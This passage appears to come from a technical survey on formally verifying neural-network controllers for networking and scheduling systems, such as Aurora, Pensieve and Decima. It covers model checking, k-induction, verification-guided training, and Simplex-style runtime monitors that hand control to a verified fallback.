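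Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, used mixed-integer programming to study Pensieve around individual inputs. In an invented stream with constant throughput, an attacker would have to move the inputs by up to 8.1% of their ranges to change the chosen bitrate. In a recorded case where Pensieve was almost undecided, 4.2% was enough. They also let one group of inputs take any value while fixing the rest, which is the same query as for a sufficient explanation. In both cases, changing the listed sizes of the next chunk did not change Pensieve's choice, even if the chunk was as large at 750 kilobits per second as at 4,300.

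Meng and colleagues had found by counting that Pensieve hardly ever picks 1,200 kilobits per second. Dethise and colleagues also followed this up, proving that this bitrate never gets the highest score when the last four throughput measurements were all 1,200, whatever the other inputs are. A player that always takes the highest-scoring action would therefore never use the bitrate on a link that exactly matches it.

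### Following the controller for several steps

whiRL, the tool that Eliyahu and colleagues developed from Verily, uses bounded model checking, which examines every possible run of up to k steps. The engineer specifies which inputs a run can start from, which inputs can follow one another, and which count as good or bad. Aurora's input in these experiments covers the last ten intervals, so each new input must repeat nine of them and add one. whiRL joins k copies of the network into a single large one and passes it to Marabou. This quickly becomes expensive. Ten copies of a 48-unit network have 480 units, which raises the number of possible combinations of unit states from 2⁴⁸ to 2⁴⁸⁰.

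A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so any run that reaches a bad input refutes it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and a short run without the good event is not enough to refute it, because the event might still come later. whiRL therefore looks for a loop, a run that returns to an earlier input without the good event and could repeat forever. For example, if a collapsing link keeps producing x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.7, the toy congestion controller never changes its rate. This one-input loop refutes the property that the controller eventually cuts its rate.

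Kazak and colleagues had already used their verifier, Verily, to search for one-input loops in Custard, an earlier congestion controller by Jay and colleagues. They checked whether constant readings with no packet loss could keep Custard sending too slowly forever on a link it had to itself. Verily proved that no such input exists, but the proof did not rule out longer loops.

whiRL did find a loop in Aurora, which can keep cutting its rate to the lowest possible value and then stay there when conditions are excellent, with no loss and latency within 1% of its minimum. whiRL also found an input for which Aurora holds its rate although at least half the packets are lost. A weaker requirement is that Aurora eventually cuts its rate when such losses continue and latency stays low, as happens on a link with a very small buffer. whiRL found no counterexample to this for k up to 8, which took hours,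 but at k = 9 it timed out after a full day.

whiRL lets network conditions change in any way from one interval to the next, whatever the controller has just done. This makes its proofs stronger, because they cover every real link, but a counterexample may depend on a link that could not exist. The loop of rate cuts is believable, however. A sender that uses less and less of a link will naturally go on seeing no loss and minimal delay.

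whiRL checked Pensieve on short videos of three to nine chunks. At every length, it found a case where Pensieve requests every chunk after the first at the lowest bitrate even though downloads are fast. It found no case where Pensieve keeps choosing higher bitrates while downloads are slow. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect the reward explains the difference, since it penalises freezing heavily and unused capacity only lightly. The longest of these videos lasts 36 seconds, so the fault may only be that Pensieve is slow to raise the bitrate at the start of a video.

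### Proofs over unlimited time

Bounded model checking examines only the first k steps of a run. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes whiRL 2.0, which adds k-induction. To prove a liveness property, the tool searches for k consecutive steps without a good event, starting from any input, including inputs the system might never reach. If no such sequence exists, no run of any length can go k steps without a good event. If one does exist, the result is inconclusive because its first input may be unreachable, and the tool tries a larger k. To prove a safety property, it similarly shows that no chain of k steps can end in a bad input, and uses bounded model checking for runs too short to contain such a chain.

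Suppose the toy controller is sending over a full link. The share of acknowledged packets stays at x₁ = 0.9, and latency growth x₂ rises by at least 0.2 after every interval in which the controller does not cut its rate. The property to verify is that the controller eventually cuts its rate.

- For k = 4, a sequence without a cut exists. If x₂ is 0, 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, the outputs are 1.8, 1.3, 0.7 and 0.1.
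- For k = 5, none exists. By the fifth interval x₂ is at least 0.8, so y is at most −0.5 and the controller cuts.

The controller can therefore never go five intervals without a cut, however long the system runs. The proof depends on the assumption about the link, which excludes the loop at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.7.

With k-induction, whiRL 2.0 proved that Aurora eventually raises its rate if excellent conditions persist (k = 2, proved in a few seconds) and eventually cuts it if heavy losses persist while latency stays low (k = 5, proved in about four and a half hours). The first result is weaker than it sounds, because a controller that alternated between tiny increases and large cuts would satisfy the property while its rate fell towards zero.

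The Pensieve proof needed only k = 1, but it covers a narrow set of conditions. The buffer is four seconds, and the eight most recent chunks all took the same time to download, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. Under these conditions, Pensieve never chooses the highest bitrate, though it might still choose the second highest.

| Controller | Requirement | Verily or whiRL | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
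| Aurora | eventually changes its rate in excellent conditions | no counterexample up to k = 10 | follows from the next row |
| Aurora | eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions | false | proved |
| Aurora | cuts its rate at once under heavy loss with low latency | false | – |
| Aurora | eventually cuts its rate under heavy loss with low latency | no counterexample up to k = 8 | proved |
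| Pensieve | eventually leaves the lowest bitrate when downloads are fast | false | – |
| Pensieve | eventually avoids high bitrates when downloads are slow | no counterexample up to k = 8 | proved for the top bitrate, in narrow conditions |
| DeepRM | starts a lone large job on an idle cluster | proved | – |
| DeepRM | starts one of five small jobs on a half-full cluster | false | proved |
| DeepRM | waits when the cluster is full and five identical jobs are queued | false | proved never to wait |

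The last row comes from a more general proof that, when the queue holds five identical jobs, DeepRM always scores starting the second job above waiting, however busy the cluster is. The counterexamples on a full cluster therefore reflect a consistent mistake rather than isolated ones.

The tools' results contradict each other in two rows. Aurora cannot have a loop in which it only cuts its rate if every two consecutive decisions include an increase, and DeepRM cannot wait on a half-full cluster if it always prefers the second job. Neither whiRL paper explains the conflict over Aurora. The most likely cause is that the researchers verified separately trained networks, since Eliyahu and colleagues tested versions of Aurora and DeepRM that they had retrained themselves. If so, a proof about a published controller may not hold for another copy trained from the same code.

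Invariants are the other main addition in whiRL 2.0. An invariant divides the possible inputs into two sets so that no step leads from the first set to the second. If every run starts in the first set and all the bad inputs are in the second, no run can reach a bad input. Finding a useful invariant is undecidable, so no program can do it in every case. In whiRL 2.0, the engineer chooses which bounds to vary, and the tool then uses binary search to find the point at which a property starts to hold.

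For Aurora, the search produced bounds on single decisions. One is the largest rate cut Aurora can make in excellent conditions, which partly fills the gap left by the proof that it eventually raises its rate. Another is the level of loss beyond which it always cuts its rate. Each bound took seconds to find and holds at every moment of a run, because it covers every input of the kind described.

The researchers then trained several Aurora controllers on the same data until they all earned similar rewards. Some failed to cut their sending rate, but only when loss had varied a lot, with the highest recent sending ratio at least twice the lowest. For others, the failures depended on how high the ratios were, and this difference did not show up in the rewards.

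### Comparing two copies of the controller

All these requirements specify the right action in advance. This is possible in extreme conditions, but in ordinary conditions nobody can say which of Pensieve's six bitrates is correct. Zangooei and colleagues call such requirements point properties. The name does not quite fit whiRL's properties, which sometimes cover a range of inputs, though usually a narrow one. Zangooei and colleagues' tool, diffRL, checks symbolic properties, which compare two decisions by the same controller without fixing the input or the action.

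Let π(x) be the action for input x, and let s be a small change to that input. A symbolic property requires that

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

for every x in the chosen region and every allowed s. The function f measures the change in the action, and d is the largest change the engineer will accept. diffRL supports two main kinds:

- **Robustness.** Every input may move by up to ε in either direction, and f is |π(x) − π(x + s)|. A small measurement error must not cause a big change in the action.
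- **Monotonicity.** Only one kind of measurement moves, in one direction, by up to ε. If the action should not fall when the measurement rises, f is π(x) − π(x + s).

The toy controller is robust, since an error of at most ε in each reading changes its output y by at most 4ε. It is also monotone in latency growth, because a higher x₂ never raises y. But it is not monotone in the share of acknowledged packets, because it sometimes lowers y when more packets get through, as LIME's weights showed.

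The two properties that hold for the toy controller do not rule out its worst fault, which is failing to react when the link collapses. Similarly, Zangooei and colleagues note that a controller that always outputs the same action would satisfy both kinds of property and still be useless. These checks therefore make sense only for a controller that already performs well.

Verifiers have difficulty with symbolic properties because the highest-scoring action depends on the input. diffRL solves this by splitting the property into pairs of actions. In the Pensieve experiments, a drop of three or more bitrate levels after a small rise in throughput counts as a violation. With the bitrates numbered 1 to 6, only six drops are that large: 4 to 1, 5 to 1, 5 to 2, 6 to 1, 6 to 2 and 6 to 3. For each pair, diffRL checks whether any allowed x and s make the first action score highest in one copy of the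 network and the second action score highest in the other. The property holds exactly when no such values exist for any of the six pairs.

For a controller choosing among n actions, checking that the action never drops by g or more levels takes (n − g)(n − g + 1)/2 queries. For CMARS, with 30 actions and g = 16, that is 105 queries. Checking robustness takes twice as many, because it must rule out rises of that size as well as drops.

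Zangooei and colleagues gave each query up to 600 seconds on each of three verifiers: Marabou, the mixed-integer solver Gurobi, and α,β-CROWN. They modified α,β-CROWN to use the conditions on the outputs when tightening its bounds, and found that it worked better dividing the input region than splitting on the states of units. In most experiments, ε was 0.01.

### Pensieve, CMARS and Aurora under diffRL

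The Pensieve properties required that a higher throughput or a fuller buffer not sharply lower the bitrate, and that small errors not change it by three or more levels. Marabou could not handle Pensieve's structure, so only the other two verifiers were used. They settled most queries over the middle 60% to 80% of each input's range, but many queries timed out over the full range.

Zangooei and colleagues compared two versions of a controller, one with 103,174 parameters and one with 27,142. The two earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but the smaller one left about 45% fewer queries unresolved on the throughput property. An engineer who plans to verify a controller therefore has good reason to try a smaller network first. Using two verifiers also helped, since about 60% of the settled queries for the larger network were answered by only one of the two.

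On the larger network, violations of the throughput property became less common as training went on, but a few remained at the end. Some queries that were safe at one stage became unsafe later. In contrast, when Eliyahu and colleagues had earlier run whiRL during training, the Aurora properties that held at the end already held after the first of seven rounds, and the others never did. Since further training can undo a property, an engineer should verify the final weights even if an earlier version passed.

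The properties checked for CMARS were that a slice should not receive much more capacity when other slices become busier, or much less when its own radio signal gets worse, and that small errors should not cause large changes. Gurobi settled every query for the networks with two hidden layers but timed out on some for those with three. With 15 actions, the three-layer controller had many more violations than the two-layer one.

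The jump from 3 resource blocks to 29 after a change of 0.001 was one of the robustness violations. The input describes a cell with little traffic, few active devices and no recent breaches of the service agreement, so the other slices might not need the capacity. A less dramatic case seems more worrying because a slice that was already breaching its agreement would lose most of its capacity. With queues half full, many devices active and some recent breaches, a small change cut the allocation from 9 blocks to 1.

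Aurora outputs a single number, so diffRL does not need to split its properties into pairs. In this version, the network's output is the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, from which Aurora draws its action. A violation occurs when a small change in the inputs moves the mean from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25, or the other way round for robustness. At exactly these limits, the chance that an increase becomes a cut is Φ(0.5)², or about 48%, where Φ is the normal distribution function. (Zangooei and colleagues give it as about 40%.)

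| Aurora property | Middle 70% of each input's range | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| More acknowledged packets should not turn an increase into a cut | proved by all three verifiers | false, found only by Gurobi |
| Lower latency should not turn an increase into a cut | proved by all three verifiers | false, found only by Gurobi |
| Small errors should not reverse the direction | proved by all three verifiers | false, found only by Gurobi |

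One such reversal may do little harm, because under Aurora's original scaling a mean of 0.25 raises the rate by about 0.6% and a mean of −0.25 lowers it by about the same amount. Repeated reversals could matter more, but diffRL compares single decisions and cannot show whether reversals would recur.

### How much of the input range is settled

"The middle 70%" applies to each input's range separately. Aurora has nine inputs, so the proofs cover only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of all combinations. For Pensieve, the middle 80% of each input's range covers less than 2% of the combinations, and the middle 60% covers less than 0.01%.

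These percentages exaggerate the problem in one way, because most combinations never occur on a real network. The more serious problem is that the gaps include ordinary conditions. For Pensieve, diffRL reaches 80% coverage by removing a tenth of the range at each end, which excludes an almost empty buffer, the condition in which a bad choice freezes the video. If Zangooei and colleagues trimmed Aurora's ranges in the same way, the proofs also leave out links with no queue, where the latency ratio is close to its minimum of one.

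Since the middle region is proved safe, every counterexample for Aurora has at least one reading outside it. An engineer could use this to find where a proof is still missing, or to decide where to add a simple hand-written rule. A timeout gives no such guidance, because the unresolved region may contain many violations or none.

### Could the counterexamples happen?

Like whiRL, diffRL allows measurement histories that no network would produce, so some of its counterexamples may be impossible. In the Pensieve experiments, throughput and download time can vary independently, so a counterexample might combine a very high throughput with a very slow download of a small chunk. diffRL accepts linear constraints that exclude unrealistic inputs, but chunk size is the product of throughput and download time, which a linear constraint cannot express exactly. Kazak and colleagues avoided the problem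 by fixing the download times, which left gaps between the values they tested.

Zangooei and colleagues consider the CMARS counterexamples to be rare but meaningful situations that were probably scarce in the training data. They base this on what the inputs describe and do not report replaying them. Starting a simulator close to each counterexample would be a stronger test, since it would show whether the system can reach that state and how much harm the bad decision does. None of these experiments included the hand-written checks that override the network in some real systems.

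### Schedulers that read a graph

Aurora, Pensieve and CMARS all take a fixed-length list of numbers as input, but a cluster scheduler must handle any number of jobs, each made up of stages that may depend on one another. Decima, a learned scheduler, represents the jobs and their stages as a graph and processes it with a graph neural network, in which each stage repeatedly combines its own data with messages from connected stages. The network then scores every stage that is ready to run, and Decima starts the one with the highest score.

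This calculation has more than 100 layers when written out as ordinary layers, whereas most verifiers were designed for fewer than 20. *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool called vegas to deal with this depth. Like other verifiers, vegas first calculates bounds forwards from the inputs. It then works backwards from the forbidden output to find what values the earlier units would need. In a small worked example, the forward pass shows that one unit lies between −0.1 and 1, but the forbidden output would require it to be −1.5 or less. No input can satisfy both, which proves the property without branching. When the two ranges do overlap, vegas uses the narrower range to improve the next forward pass.

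vegas saves further time by handling several stages together. A property such as "this stage always scores higher than any stage of job 2" would normally need a query for each stage of job 2. Decima applies the same scoring network to every stage, so vegas can give that network one range that contains the data for all of them. For runs of several decisions, it reuses the parts of the calculation that stay the same between steps.

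Wu and colleagues were particularly interested in strategy-proofness, which means that users cannot get their jobs done sooner by misreporting them. Without it, users have a reason to lie, and the whole cluster may slow down. They proved that Decima is strategy-proof in many of the cases they tested, but not all. Each proof is local, covering only conditions close to a particular set of jobs, so a user could still look for a way to benefit from lying in a mix of jobs that nobody has checked.

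### Deriving properties from older algorithms

Engineers wrote all these requirements by hand. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead derives requirements using only the recorded inputs and outputs of the older algorithms that neural networks are meant to replace. Its tool, SpecTRA, therefore also works when the source code is unavailable.

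SpecTRA keeps the situations in which the older algorithms, taken together, avoid some of the possible actions. Suppose that with a short buffer and slow downloads, one algorithm always picks the lowest bitrate and another sometimes picks the second lowest. The property would then allow either of these and forbid the other four. SpecTRA groups similar situations into boxes, each with a lower and upper limit for every input. It tries to make the total volume of the boxes as small as possible, subject to three conditions that the user sets:

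- the boxes together contain at least a certain share of the recorded situations;
- each box contains enough of them to be worth stating as a rule;
- each box allows no more than a certain number of actions.

Small boxes matter because a box also covers inputs that nobody recorded, and the older algorithms might have acted differently there.

Chaudhary and colleagues generated properties for Pensieve and Aurora and used them to find previously unknown weaknesses. They describe the properties as guidance, since a learned controller that always copied earlier algorithms could not improve on them. For example, a property based on CUBIC alone would count Aurora's better behaviour on a link with random loss as a violation. Basing properties on several algorithms reduces this risk, unless the algorithms all share a weakness.

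Zangooei and colleagues suggest deriving the properties to verify from the controller itself. If its output nearly always rises with a certain measurement in recorded traffic, a tool could propose this as a monotonicity property and use a verifier to search for exceptions. This would work well for finding rare lapses like those in CMARS. But if a controller consistently reacted in the wrong direction, the tool would propose the mistake as a requirement, so an engineer would have to review each property before relying on a proof of it.

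## Training for provable behaviour and guarding the running system

A counterexample shows where a controller fails, but the engineer still has to fix the failure. The engineer can retrain the network until the property is provable, or leave the network unchanged and add a simple mechanism that takes over before a bad action can do harm.

### Rewarding provable behaviour

Canopy puts a verifier inside the training of a congestion controller. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) first described the system in *C3* and later renamed it *Canopy*. They applied it to Orca, a learned controller that corrects TCP CUBIC instead of replacing it. CUBIC calculates a congestion window, which limits how much data can be in transit at once. At regular intervals, Orca's network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and the sender multiplies CUBIC's window by 2²ᵃ, a factor between ¼ and 4.

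Yang and colleagues found that random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay could make Orca keep a small window on a nearly empty link. Even without errors, Orca sometimes cut the window to less than half of what CUBIC suggested and kept it there. They wrote two properties to rule out such behaviour and trained a separate model for each:

- **Performance.** If queueing delay has recently stayed in the top quarter of its range, the window must not grow. If delay has stayed in the bottom quarter, the window must not shrink.
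- **Robustness.** An error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

Each training step with Canopy adds a check to the usual reward:

1. The verifier takes the current measurements and replaces the delay readings with the whole range in the property. It leaves the other measurements at their observed values.
2. It divides this range into five parts and uses interval bounds to find the possible outputs for each.
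3. It scores the result by the share of the output range that the property allows. The score is 1 if all of the range is allowed and 0 if none is.
4. The controller receives (1 − λ) × Orca's usual reward + λ × the verifier's score, with λ = 0.25 in the main experiments.

Suppose the toy congestion controller must output y ≤ −0.1 whenever latency growth x₂ is at least 0.7, and a training step observes x₁ = 0.2. The output then ranges from −0.2 to 0. Half of this range satisfies the property, so the score is 0.5. Training might lower the constant 1 in the second unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With a constant of 0.9, the output ranges from −0.3 to 0 and the score rises to 0.67. With 0.8, it ranges from −0.4 to −0.1 and the score is 1. A verifier that returned only pass or fail would have failed both of the first two versions, so the training algorithm would have had no evidence that the first change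 helped.

The repair has two weaknesses. The check kept x₁ at 0.2, so it missed the case x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.7, where the new controller still outputs 0 although even more packets are being lost. The repair also breaks a property that the original controller satisfied. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, y is now −0.2, so the controller cuts its rate in fairly good conditions. To prevent this, the engineer would have to include the older property in the score.

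### What Orca gained and lost

Yang and colleagues tested the first version of Canopy on 22 emulated links, four of them based on recordings of real networks. At every step, the verifier divided the delay range into 50 parts and certified the step only if it could prove the property for every part. The model trained for performance passed on 50 to 66% of steps for high delay and 62 to 71% for low delay, 1.8 to 6.5 times as often as Orca. For robustness, Canopy passed on 44 to 70% of steps and Orca on under 5%.

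Canopy's performance model also kept queues shorter. On links with small buffers, its 95th-percentile delay was 7 to 38% lower than Orca's, and it used up to 5% more of the link's capacity. With buffers five times as large, its delay was 29 to 78% lower, but it used 7.5% less of the capacity on highly variable links. This loss occurs because the property lets the window keep shrinking until delay falls into the bottom quarter of its range. A large buffer takes a long time to drain that far, and the link can stand partly idle in the meantime.

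Canopy had lower delays than CUBIC in every test group and used 2 to 7% more of the link than TCP Vegas, an older method that slows down when delay rises. The robustness model lost at most 2% of its link use when the delay readings contained errors, whereas Orca lost up to 18%.

A larger λ pushes the controller further towards satisfying the property. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 cut delay by another 42% but also cut link use by 10.1%. The extra checks slowed training to about a fifth of Orca's usual speed. During Orca's ordinary training, the verifier's score fell while the reward rose, so more of that training would probably have made the property harder to prove.

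Canopy's certificates are too incomplete to count as a guarantee. At least 29% of steps had none, and each certificate holds only for the values that the other measurements had at that step. Interval bounds are loose, so some of the uncertified steps may still satisfy the property. Orca's network has only two hidden layers of 256 units, so a complete verifier could probably settle many of these cases.

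### Certified training and retraining on counterexamples

Certified training uses the verifier's bounds more directly. It adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, whenever the worst output in a region could break the property. The training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects this penalty and adjust the weights accordingly. Canopy's controller receives only a score, so its training has to find what raises that score by trial and error.

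Another approach is to collect the inputs on which the network fails and train on those. *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems* (Tan, Zhu and Guo, 2021) introduces Ouroboros, which trains a network and passes it to a verifier. Ouroboros adds any counterexamples to the training data with the right answers and retrains the network, repeating this until a proof succeeds or time runs out. Flood and colleagues used a similar loop to make their nmap properties provable.

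Tan and colleagues tried the loop on a database index, in which small networks predict where a record sits in a sorted list. Predictions had to be within 100 places of the true position for every possible key, including keys not in the database, whose true position is where they would be inserted. Six of the ten second-stage models passed immediately. If a model failed after five rounds of retraining, the researchers loosened its limit by 50 places. Three models passed with a limit of 150, and the last needed 13 rounds and a second loosening. This works for a database because it can tolerate a longer search, but engineers cannot loosen a safety limit just because training failed to meet it.

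*Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) speeds up the loop of training and verification. The verifier returns several counterexamples from different parts of the region, and Ouroboros adds more training data around them. It also tests each new network on old counterexamples before verifying it, and skips the slow verification run if the network still gets them wrong. When a counterexample has no known right answer, training penalises only the amount by which the output breaks the requirement. For example, if the output must stay below 10 and the network gives 20, the penalty is 10.

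The table compares ordinary networks with those from Ouroboros. The rule-based tests use data generated from the required properties.

| What the network predicts | Ordinary network, normal tests | Ordinary network, rule-based tests | Ouroboros, normal tests | Ouroboros, rule-based tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how long a program will need a piece of memory | 86.0% | 23.2% | 87.6% | 100% |
| how many records a query will return | 88.9% | 1.6% | 88.0% | 100% |
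| whether a storage request will be slow | 96.1% | 1.9% | 97.7% | 100% |
| whether an item belongs to a set | 99.9% | 4.7% | 99.5% | 78.6% |

The last network's property allowed it to pass verification with a small share of errors. Accuracy on normal tests hardly changed, which suggests that violating the properties had brought the ordinarily trained networks no benefit. The networks are small, though, and Wei and colleagues simplified some of them because Ouroboros supports only basic layers.

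Wei and colleagues also compared the loop with a penalty modelled on CROWN-IBP, a certified training method. For an index of 145,000 keys, the loop produced a verified network in four hours, while the version with the penalty had not finished after 24 hours. But that network had only one input. With hundreds of inputs, each counterexample would cover far less of the region, and certified training might do better.

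### Networks that are monotone by design

Some properties need neither a verifier nor retraining, because an engineer can build them into the network. For example, a ReLU network cannot lower its output when an input rises if every chain of weights from that input to the output multiplies to a positive number or zero. The toy controller breaks this rule. Its second unit rises with the share of acknowledged packets, x₁, but has a weight of −1. A monotone alternative is

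y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.7 this gives −0.5, so the controller now responds to the collapsing link. It still never cuts its rate when x₁ is at least 0.5 and x₂ at most 0.5, because x₁ cannot be smaller than x₂ there. The signs of the weights prove, without any search, that y never falls as x₁ rises.

The same method does not carry over directly to Pensieve. Even if every bitrate's score rises with throughput, the score for a low bitrate could rise fastest and overtake the others. The engineer would instead have to make the gap between each bitrate's score and that of the next lower bitrate rise with throughput. A monotone design also rules out useful exceptions, and monotonicity is only one property an engineer might want.

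Ouroboros can prove monotonicity for a network without this structure by bounding its slope. In the original toy controller, the slope in x₁ lies between −1 and 2, so Ouroboros would split the region until it found a part where the slope is always −1, which refutes the property.

### Correcting the output instead

A few lines of code could enforce Canopy's performance property by keeping the window from growing whenever delay is high. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this shielding. The neural network stays in control, but a separate component rejects or modifies actions that would leave a safe region. The property would then hold at every step, which Canopy's training did not achieve.

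Wei and colleagues give three reasons why such rules may not be enough. First, a scheduler should never leave a job waiting forever, but it is unclear how to express this as a correction to a single decision. Second, extra rules take time to run, and many systems use a network because it is fast. Third, engineers have to keep the rules consistent with the network whenever either changes.

An, Stankovic and Ma (2026) try to combine training and correction in LogiC-Diff, a system that protects forecasting models in cyber-physical systems, where software monitors or controls physical equipment. The main test was to predict six hours of traffic and air quality in Los Angeles from the previous 24. Engineers write the requirements in signal temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary inequalities. A rule might require a reading to stay between two limits for an hour, or a second sensor to respond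 within a set time.

LogiC-Diff first finds the signal closest to the received measurements among those that obey the rules. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, also estimates the genuine measurements. The forecaster receives a weighted average of the two, and a second stage processes the forecast in the same way.

On unaltered data, LogiC-Diff's mean squared error was 0.155, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.154. LogiC-Diff cut the error from 0.469 to 0.246 when sensors dropped out, and from 0.538 to 0.207 when an attacker replayed old readings. When an attacker who knew the model made small changes to the data, LogiC-Diff's error was 0.197, compared with 0.226 for the best adversarially trained model.

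However, LogiC-Diff doesn't guarantee that the forecast obeys the rules. Its forecasts satisfied 88.1% of them on unaltered data, barely more than the undefended model's 87.5%, and 85 to 89% in the main attack tests. One reason is that it averages the corrected signal with the diffusion estimate, and the average can break a rule that the corrected signal satisfies. For example, if a value must be at least 20, the corrected signal might be 20 and the diffusion estimate 10, and an equal mix of the two gives 15.

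Replacing the final forecast with the nearest one that obeys the rules necessarily raises compliance to 100%. In An and colleagues' table, adding this correction to LogiC-Diff also lowers the error from 0.197 to 0.173, but in the text they describe the combination as worse than LogiC-Diff alone. The text and table are also inconsistent about how well the correction works without the diffusion stages, so its effect on accuracy is uncertain.

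Any method of this kind depends on its rules. An and colleagues found that leaving out a moderate number of rules did little harm, but wrong, contradictory or overly tight rules made the forecasts noticeably worse.

### Handing control to a fallback

Correcting single actions may come too late. If an aircraft is already too low to pull up, no action can save it. The Simplex architecture is designed to hand over control before that point. It has four parts:

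- an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, which normally runs the system;
- a fallback controller, which is simple enough to verify;
- a monitor, which watches the state of the system;
- a switching rule, which determines when the fallback takes over.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares pairing a network with a fallback controller to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The fallback does not have to match the network's performance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The untrusted controller in these designs can even be a human pilot.

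### When it is safe to switch

A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set R of admissible states that are recoverable. If the fallback controller takes over while the system is in R, the system stays in R from then on.

The monitor should accept the network's action only if every state the system could reach before the next check is in R. Otherwise the fallback acts. Checking only the present state would not be enough, because one bad action could take the system out of R before the next check. Under this rule, a system that starts in R never leaves it, because accepted actions keep it in R and the fallback does so by definition.

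Suppose a buffer holds 100 packets, q of which are already waiting, and a sender exceeds the capacity of the link by e packets per second. The fallback lowers the sending rate by 1,000 packets per second every second. The excess therefore disappears after e/1,000 seconds, during which it averages e/2, so the queue grows by e²/2,000 packets. The state is recoverable if

q + e²/2,000 ≤ 100.

Let q = 70 and e = 200, and let the monitor check every 0.1 seconds. If the fallback took over now, the queue would peak at 70 + 20 = 90, so the state is recoverable. Suppose the link has collapsed, and the toy controller reads x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.7 and leaves its rate unchanged. By the next check, q would be 90 and e still 200, and the queue would peak at 110 even if the fallback then took over. The monitor therefore has to switch now, although the buffer is only 70% full. If the controller instead lowered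 its rate as fast as the fallback does, the queue would peak at 90, and the monitor could accept the action.

A monitor that cannot predict the effect of a particular action can shrink R by the greatest distance the state could move between checks. Calculating the reachable states while the system runs is more precise. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, the fallback takes over a vehicle if the region that vehicle could reach touches an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

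All this assumes that somebody has verified the fallback in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification, so the fallback can itself be a neural network. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

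### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two working systems for *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. In both, the network runs in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback run in another on the same board, so a crash or break-in on the network's side should not disable the monitor or fallback. In the first system, the monitor also checks for late outputs from the network.

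That system balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, using a network with 128 hidden units. Its state x consists of two angles and two speeds. Nesti and colleagues estimated the recoverable region as an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where P is a matrix found by optimisation. The fallback takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control to the network once it falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the controllers from alternating rapidly. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the fallback steadied it and then returned control to the network.

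The monitor checks only the present state, but Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a safe switch would require predicting the next one. They left this prediction out because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they never saw the omission cause a failure. They also simulated many states on the edge of the region, with the pendulum's physical parameters varied by 5%, and the fallback recovered from all of them, which is good test evidence but not a proof.

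The second system is a wheeled rover that drives along a corridor. As it approaches an obstacle, the fallback limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. The researchers also tested the forward zones at close to the rover's top speed of 3 metres per second, and the rover stopped in time.

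The side zones were smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many false stops. Nesti and colleagues justify the smaller size by noting that the network's output never exceeds 1 metre per second. But in a simulated attack they doubled that output, so the limit no longer held. The rover finished the course without a collision, though one successful run does not show that the side zones are large enough at the higher speed.

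### How much performance a cautious monitor gives away

In the queue example, the link's capacity stayed constant. If it could suddenly drop by 300 packets per second, the monitor would have to require q + (e + 300)²/2,000 ≤ 100. With e = 100, it would allow a queue of only 20 packets, compared with 95 before. If such drops were rare, the fallback would often take over unnecessarily.

The performance lost by switching depends on how much worse the fallback performs. If a monitor had CUBIC in control instead of Aurora half the time, average use of a varying link would fall from 93% to about 78% by *Fair-Aurora*'s figures, even if the switching itself caused no loss. CUBIC is also a questionable fallback because, despite its long record of use, there is no proof that it will keep a queue below a given length. A detector of altered inputs could also trigger the switch, but its false alarms would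 add to the time spent on the fallback.

Better estimates of the recoverable region can reduce unnecessary switches. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) constructs these regions at runtime for designs with several candidate controllers.

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) instead retrain the network on the situations that triggered the switch to the fallback. Their system also returns control to the network when it is safe, whereas the fallback in the traditional design keeps control permanently. They report that the networks became safer without losing much performance in tests on a ground rover, an artificial pancreas and other systems. Retraining invalidates any earlier proof about the network's weights, but the Simplex guarantee still holds because it never depended on them.

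## Deadlines and competing objectives

A monitor must finish its check early enough to hand control to a fallback in time. In the proofs described so far, the network produces its output instantly and has only one requirement to meet. A deployed controller has a deadline for every action, and its operator usually has several conflicting objectives.

### Four tasks with different time limits

The network has to run within one control period, the time between two decisions, and so does any monitor or detector that can block its action. An explanation can usually wait until after the event, while a proof can take as long as the engineer is willing to delay deployment.

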